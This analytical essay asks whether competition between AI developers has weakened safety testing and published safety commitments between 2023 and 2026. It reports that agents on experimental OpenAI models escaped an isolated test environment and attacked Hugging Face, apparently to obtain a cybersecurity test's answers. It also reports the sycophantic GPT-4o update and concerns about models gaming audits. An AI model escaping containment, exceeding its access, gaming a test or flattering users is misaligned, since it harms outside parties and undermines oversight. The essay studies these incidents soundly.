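OpenAI first ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality. Experienced staff then talked to the model to see how it felt to use. Separate safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of real users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

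The update did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, but some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It went with the results, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), an independent software developer, also thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts.

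OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many of them to the faulty update.

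This episode is poor evidence that competition hurries releases. OpenAI mentioned no rival or deadline in its account, and it appears to have completed its usual process. Competition might have made it more eager to please users, but a monopolist might have done the same, as with El and Zou's experiment. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

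### Late system cards and another "code red"

Some developers have released a model first and documented its safety later. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, three months after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a card six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company. Musk, who runs xAI, said in court in 2026 that he did not know what "safety cards" were (*Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*).

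As with Muse Wonder, a company that publishes a card late may still have run its tests, but outsiders can't check them while millions of people start using the model. Competition is a plausible reason for the delay, since writing a card takes staff time and few customers will wait for one. But by 2025 some rival had nearly always launched something in the previous few weeks, so a rival's recent launch is now only weak evidence of why a company acted.

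OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 is easier to trace. Google released the model in November 2025, and it soon led the industry rankings. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to staff. Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI then moved up the planned release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9. The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

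Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, denied that the code red was the reason for the launch date. She said the model had been "in the works for a while" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Customers such as the note-taking company Notion had been trying it for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo. Both accounts could be true, because a company can work on a model for many months and still bring the launch forward by a week or two.

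None of this shows that OpenAI cut safety tests. Some employees reportedly wanted to postpone the launch, but International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* says they wanted to develop the model further, which isn't necessarily a safety concern. Competition also slowed some of OpenAI's other work, because the memo delayed advertising and AI agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT.

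### What the courts have heard

In April and May 2026, a jury in Oakland heard Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Altman's statement was false, and Murati said she did not believe he had been telling the truth. The Florida Attorney General describes what seems to be the same episode, dates it to 2023, and quotes OpenAI's general counsel as confused about where Altman "got that impression".

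Sworn testimony about one specific review is better evidence than an anonymous complaint about culture. The testimony suggests that Altman wanted to depart from normal practice, but it doesn't suggest that he wanted to because of a rival or that the model was released without review.

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified at the OpenAI trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). A former member of the safety team said the company had drifted from its mission (Swift, *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, 2026). Several other witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned safety for profit (Miller, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst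 during company-wide meeting*, 2026). The jury, which was not deciding how long a company should test a model, sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

The most serious incident of 2026 happened during a test. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack. Hugging Face found that the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had reached five customer datasets.

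California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards when it experimented with models it knew to be dangerous, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

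California blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development". This is an allegation of haste, but a company can rush without a close competitor. The allegation also concerns work done before any release, where a race to develop models matters more than a race to sell them.

In February, OpenAI disputed a watchdog group's claim that it had broken California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

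### The model Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic first offered it to companies such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco to test against their own products (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026)). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

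Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published one without selling the model.

In a race to the bottom, a developer in this position would release before someone catches up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month, and Sexton thinks its abilities were similar to those of the version Anthropic eventually sold. Anthropic still waited nine weeks, until June 9, according to mythos.one, a website about the model. It then released Fable 5, which passed high-risk requests to an older model, and Mythos 5, which lifted some of those safeguards for trusted partners.

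Anthropic may have given up less than it seems by holding back its best model. It sells mainly to businesses, and the first users included some of the world's largest technology companies. The announcement brought a lot of publicity, and a general release of such a large model would probably have used many scarce chips. The extra weeks didn't make Fable's safeguards secure, since another company soon found a way around them. But Anthropic kept the model off the general market while a close rival launched a new one, so competition doesn't decide every release.

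OpenAI had shown restraint earlier. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, which many people called overcautious (Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos*). It risked little commercially, because hardly anyone was selling chatbots then. It risked much more in July 2025, when it postponed an open-weight model for further safety tests on the grounds that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Before releasing that model in August, OpenAI fine-tuned it on biological data to see how dangerous it could become, the kind of test that the *Financial Times* had found missing in April.

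### Other reasons for faster releases

OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Between August 2025 and April 2026 it released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, about one model every seven weeks. If it had tested each model for six months after finishing it, and kept everything else on the same schedule, each would have been out of date before its release.

Many of these were smaller steps than the one to GPT-4, and a small change should need less testing, but small changes add up. If each of ten updates makes a model 5% more capable on some measure, the tenth version is 63% more capable than the original. A company that ran its full tests only when a model was 20% more capable than the one before it would never run them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and after withdrawing the one that flattered users, it concluded that there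 is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Developers also learn from earlier releases. After OpenAI saw sycophancy in practice, it began adding sycophancy tests to its review of new models. Such tests take much less time to run than to invent, so a later model can get more checks in fewer days.

Altman went further at a conference in April 2025, arguing that developers learn to make AI safe by releasing it early, "while the stakes are relatively low". People use chatbots in ways that testers don't anticipate, and it's better to discover a fault in a weak model than in a powerful one. If a company kept its models private for three years, the public would encounter all the new abilities at once.

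The flattering update partly supports him, because review before release missed the fault and the public found it in two days. But his argument, like the case for early release in Choi and colleagues' model, holds only if the company can undo the release in time. A user who builds a weapon with a model's help won't report the problem. The argument also gives little guidance on how many people should get a new model first. Anthropic learned about Mythos from a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI gave its update to everyone. The Florida Attorney General rejects the premise and says the stakes are already high for the people ChatGPT has harmed.

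Altman's argument also suits a company that wants to release quickly for other reasons. That doesn't make it wrong, but it would be more convincing if companies routinely released models to small groups first and expanded access only when the results were good.

### Why weeks are a poor measure

Suppose a team needs eight weeks on average to find a particular fault and has the same chance of finding it each day until it does. Its chance of finding the fault within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/8), or 12% after one week and 96% after 26. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the chance after one week rises to 71%. If no test looks for the fault, the chance is zero however long testing lasts, as it nearly was for sycophancy.

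Depending on the fault, a week of testing in 2025 may have revealed as much as several weeks in 2022, or almost nothing. Automation helps most with questions already written down. It helps less when experts have to get to know a model, or when a study has to follow novices for weeks to see whether the model helps them. These slower methods are the most likely to reveal something new, but they are also the first that a short schedule rules out.

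The number of weeks spent testing also doesn't show who did it, whether they had the final model, or whether anyone could stop the launch. OpenAI's expert testers had enough time to notice that something was wrong with the April update, but the company gave their opinion too little weight. The attack on Hugging Face shows that testing can also be dangerous. More weeks in a badly isolated environment would have given the agents more chances to escape.

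### Who speaks up

Most of what outsiders know about testing comes from people who were unhappy with it, because few satisfied people contact journalists. If 200 people work on a launch and ten of them think it was rushed, a newspaper could cite eight critics even though the other 190 people were satisfied.

This objection applies less to the *Financial Times* report than to most, because the report's main claim was about how long testing took, and OpenAI agreed that the time had fallen. The claim that the schedule was reckless is an opinion, and the people who hold it most strongly are the most likely to talk to reporters.

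Resignations are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as the more careful company (Fortune (2024)). But he also complained specifically that his team couldn't get the computing power it needed.

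OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, mostly on its oldest chips. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the promise was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023 and its total has grown quickly since. Still, the researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better chips for products that made money. If they were right, competition for customers reduced safety work without shortening any tests.

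Lawsuits also affect which evidence becomes public. Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers used the testimony of former OpenAI insiders to attack Altman's credibility (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). When asked, Musk said that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, and agreed that xAI has the same risk (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). But nobody has put xAI's testers through weeks of questioning under oath. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI partly because it is famous and people keep suing it, so its record may be no worse than that of a company with fewer leaks.

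Some bias runs the other way. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to agree in writing not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, which must have kept some of them quiet. Some worried people have also stayed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

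### Speed, safety practice and harm

Competition has very probably made some releases earlier. Bard is the clearest case, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are likely ones. The reported change for GPT-5.2 was a week or two, which is short compared with the time it takes to build a model but can be a large part of the time left for final tests.

Competition has probably weakened some safety practices too, though the evidence comes mainly from one company and much of it is anonymous. OpenAI shortened its testing periods and, for a time, seems to have omitted some fine-tuning tests it had promised. Meanwhile, developers added tests that didn't exist in 2023, and Anthropic documented Mythos at far greater length than OpenAI had documented GPT-4. Developers may well test more than they did three years ago, but still less than their new models require.

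The evidence on harm is the weakest. People have been hurt, and some families blame GPT-4o for a death, but nobody has shown that competition cut short a test that would have prevented a particular injury. The two best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026, the flattering update and the attack on Hugging Face, have no proven link to pressure from a rival.

The two incidents do differ in who was hurt. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery and complained, and OpenAI began removing it within three days. Hugging Face was not the customer in the other incident, a test, and by California's account OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. Like Dafoe, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects market forces to do less to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

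## Have developers' published safety commitments weakened?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. Companies usually keep old versions online, so these policies are one of the few parts of safety practice that outsiders can compare line by line.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's original framework (2023) scored models from low to critical in four areas of danger. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced the scores with two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model rated High could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI can release such a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of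 billions of dollars in damage.

Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release anything above "medium risk". The contrast is a little unfair, because the old limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, so a very capable model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either version.

Other changes did loosen the rules. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test versions of each model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 text mentions such tests only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, so OpenAI can skip them for most of its products. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that usage rules could deal with it. A model can now become much more persuasive without triggering any condition for release.

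OpenAI also tightened its Preparedness Framework by adding safeguards against models that act against their developer's wishes, including when those models are used inside the company. The safety commentator ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version "clearly better but underspecified".

The most disputed addition concerned competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the revision, shortened the clause to "we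 may adjust our requirements", and Fortune reported criticism of that line. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

Under another passage, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient by considering, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have released. A careless rival could therefore affect an ordinary review without OpenAI having to tell anyone.

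### How one lapse can spread

Suppose Birch releases a model that gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Alder's filters block such help, but they also block some harmless biology questions, which drives away some customers. The filters now prevent much less harm, because an attacker can use Birch's model instead. A clause like OpenAI's lets Alder drop the filters, so Birch can't expect to keep all the customers it gained by being careless.

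But every careful firm can reason like this. Suppose Alder and a third firm, Cedar, each block 95% of dangerous requests, while Birch blocks 40%. If Alder and Cedar both had OpenAI's clause, and both judged that the extra risk was small, each could drop to 41%. Birch, the least careful firm, would then set the standard for all three. Because they promised to stay ahead of Birch, Alder and Cedar would have to improve if it did, but the clause gives Birch no reason to improve.

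The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes two ways to set a baseline for risk. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, or count only marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk that already exists. OpenAI does both. It rates a model's biological capability by how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release can't lower the rating, but it can lower the safeguards that the rating requires.

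Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for misuse if the rival's model is equally capable and can't be recalled, as with open weights, but less so if the rival could fix its model within a week. It is a poor measure for models that escape human control, because a second uncontrolled model is dangerous whatever the first one does. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. OpenAI's clause covers all three areas the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, where losing control is a central worry.

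### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's early policy set out the safeguards required at each successive level of model capability. In the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the promise covered deployment as well as development.

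Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. In 2023 the company made one for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote also let it lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic, which is known for caution, therefore had a similar clause before OpenAI did.

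The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went much further. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against people who want help making known biological or chemical weapons. But it writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promises about more advanced models depend on competitors:

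| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
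| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic no longer promises to wait when it is in a close race against a careless rival, although by Dafoe's reasoning close races create the most pressure to cut corners.

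Anthropic and OpenAI also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has lapsed. Anthropic can proceed unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that all its rivals are careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this evidence.

In return, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that states whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Outsiders should learn more about why Anthropic went ahead with a model, although they now know less in advance about what would make it stop.

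Anthropic said it faced a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement relayed by Firstpost, the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

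The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's promises worthless. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, blamed AI companies for the race itself. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they had spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

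The damage to trust is serious, especially since Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had arisen. But if Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure, it was better to say so early than to let governments and other companies rely on it.

Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and it let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The July version, 3.4, still has the appendix on competitors.

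### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. It wrote that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not list conditions, as OpenAI did. In September 2025, version 3.0 of the framework added harmful manipulation to the dangers Google DeepMind tracks, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from those it tracks.

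The definition of danger in Meta's February 2025 framework could have let Meta relax its commitments because of a rival's model, although the framework had no clause about rivals' lapses. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. Meta has since revised the framework.

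xAI used fixed numbers in August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. A competitor's behaviour can't move a limit like this. But a fixed limit can be lax from the start, and being dishonest just under half the time is a low standard.

### When a model reached the highest level

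In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical capability, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a partial halt. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and still linked to the 2025 announcement of the framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*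 that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

OpenAI therefore slowed down but did not completely "halt", and it did not rewrite the document in time. It could reasonably reply that it had specified stronger safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating.

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more of this work on the same chips. OpenAI added the requirement while Anthropic was close behind or ahead, so competition doesn't always prevent a developer from tightening its rules.

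However, it took a serious incident to bring this about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company said the attack was not the only reason for the changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

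### Scores and grades

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, up from none in mid-2023. The average developer has therefore promised more over time, even though Anthropic has given up one of the strongest promises.

Most of the twelve frameworks promise little that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

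AI companies have had only a few years to develop such practices, so these scores are less alarming than they would be for an airline. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to competitors. They published these findings in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite.

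In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point only if a company's own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

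A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had agreed to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. They also have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and some barely develop models. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, but large developers also have more staff to write public reports. OpenAI scored high because it documented a lot, which is compatible with the complaints about its testing times.

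Both studies give a single snapshot. The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index several times, so it gives some idea of a trend. A panel of experts grades each company on its published policies, its conduct and its answers to a questionnaire:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
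| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five improved during a year of intense competition. But the institute changed its indicators between editions, and a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. No company scored above a D in either 2025 edition for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. These grades also predate the major changes of 2026.

### Laws as a floor

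California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties but takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which also requires a safety framework.

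California's law prevents a company from quietly abandoning its framework, but it doesn't specify how strict the framework must be, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $2.1 billion on revenue of $70 billion. The EU's code also commits developers not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, although they largely define "unacceptable" themselves.

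Vague wording also makes enforcement harder. The watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to read OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, and the watchdog argued that this required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues also consider it unclear what would count as a violation under California's law.

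The leading developers now separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Less than eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law did not prevent this because Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets its duties in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy and can define catastrophic risk differently. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

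The law has restored at least one risk category that OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but a year later it included harmful manipulation in its new governance framework because the EU's code requires developers to assess it. The two categories overlap a great deal, though they are not identical. The requirement also applies to OpenAI's rivals in Europe.

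### Why companies change their promises

A company's written policy is an imperfect guide to its conduct. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it stated in the model card that its policy had not required this. A company can also apply a strict written rule carelessly, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

It is even harder to tell why a company changed a rule. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It had missed the three-month deadline by three days, and said the delay had let its staff do better tests. Anthropic may have learned from experience or may have wanted a rule that was easier to meet, and the text would look the same either way.

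Politics may also matter. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause during a dispute with the US Defense Department, which cut its use of Claude after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic was resisting the government on the issues the government had raised, which is a reason to doubt that it dropped the promise as a concession.

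Anthropic's rewrite is still the clearest case of competition weakening a written commitment, because the company gave competition as a reason. But blaming rivals is also more flattering than admitting that the required safeguards were too expensive or too difficult. If every major developer accepted a common rule, it would be easier to tell which explanation was right, because a company that had dropped its promise to pause only because of its rivals should then be willing to make it again.

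## Can competition improve safety?

Anthropic blamed its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause, but it has long argued that rivalry can make AI safer. It calls this a race to the top, in which companies have reason to strengthen their safeguards because others do. Its statement of values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, describes the goal as a market where developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems".

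Competition may improve safety because customers want reliable models. A business can lose money when a model invents a fact or leaks a secret, so it has reason to pay more for a model that rarely does either. A developer whose product fails in public may lose sales, and if it must also compensate the people harmed, preventing the failure may cost less than letting it happen. Developers can also copy safety measures that work for their rivals. Some safety research makes a model easier to sell, such as research on getting it to follow instructions.

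### Safety research that improves the product

Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, builds on that last point in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*. He argues that the pressure to release new models has also pushed developers to build better tools for alignment, meaning getting a model to do what people intend. His main example is Petri, an AI agent from Anthropic that audits other models. It puts a model through long, realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, and a second model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Petri gave his team its first alignment measure to "hill-climb on", or improve against step by step.

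The scores for bad behaviour fell sharply during 2025. Rinehart reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but calls xAI "a different story altogether". He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people often learn which measures make them safer only by trying them, and that a society stops learning when it stops experimenting.

Automated audits are probably the best reason to think that speed and safety can improve together, because they let a developer run many more checks in the same time. But falling scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. A monopolist would also want its model to follow instructions, and xAI faced the same rivals as everyone else. A developer that trains against a score may also get a model that behaves well mainly in tests. Rinehart himself says the trend may not survive the next large jump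 in capability. A better average score also doesn't rule out a rare disaster, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face three months after he wrote.

### What business buyers pay for

There is decent evidence that some businesses care about safety. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), an executive at the software company Salesforce said its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

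Buyers also want someone to pay if an AI product causes losses. Trout writes that developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber insurance. In June 2023, Adobe promised to cover business customers' legal costs if its image generator infringed a copyright. Microsoft made a similar promise in September, and OpenAI in November. No law required this, so competition for business customers is the most likely explanation. Several insurers now sell cover for mistakes by AI products.

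But safety is only one of the things businesses pay for, and probably not the main one. Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to its performance at work such as coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began using Claude in its office software because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites an early 2026 survey of 820 decision-makers, in which the leading measures of success for AI were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). These are measures of results rather than criteria for choosing a supplier, but they suggest that a safer model would be hard to sell if it were also slower and more expensive.

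Economic theory is also divided, even about harms to customers. In the models Trout reviews, firms with nearly interchangeable products may spend more on safety than it is worth to take customers from each other. But when more firms share a market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the fixed cost of safety research. Reputation also does less to keep quality up as competition grows.

### The rush to Claude

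Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract on February 27, 2026, because it refused to loosen its limits on military use, and consumers seemed to reward it for keeping to that principle. OpenAI's replacement deal was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

Claude had been around 42nd among free iPhone apps in early February, KQ2 reported. By Saturday it was first. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people signed up for Claude each day of the following week.

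Given the timing, the dispute very likely caused much of the jump, although Claude was already gaining attention from new products and a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI. The jump was small next to ChatGPT's audience. A week at a million sign-ups a day is 7 million people, less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. OpenAI's audience kept growing that year, so the boycott did it no visible lasting damage.

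The new customers were also reacting to a public quarrel about how the government could use a model. They could not see how carefully either company had tested its models. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had agreed to limits in OpenAI's deal similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. People signed up even though Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause three days before it lost the contract.

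### When something goes wrong

Investors can punish a visible failure quickly. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual error about a telescope. Some of that fall may have reflected concern about competition from Microsoft, but it still gave Google a strong reason to check future advertisements for errors.

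The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious than a mistake about a telescope, but it hurt an outside company. Two months later, OpenAI was still adding users and planning to raise more money. It may have lost sales that aren't publicly visible. It also tightened its safety rules, but fear of regulators or alarm within the company explains that better than a loss of customers.

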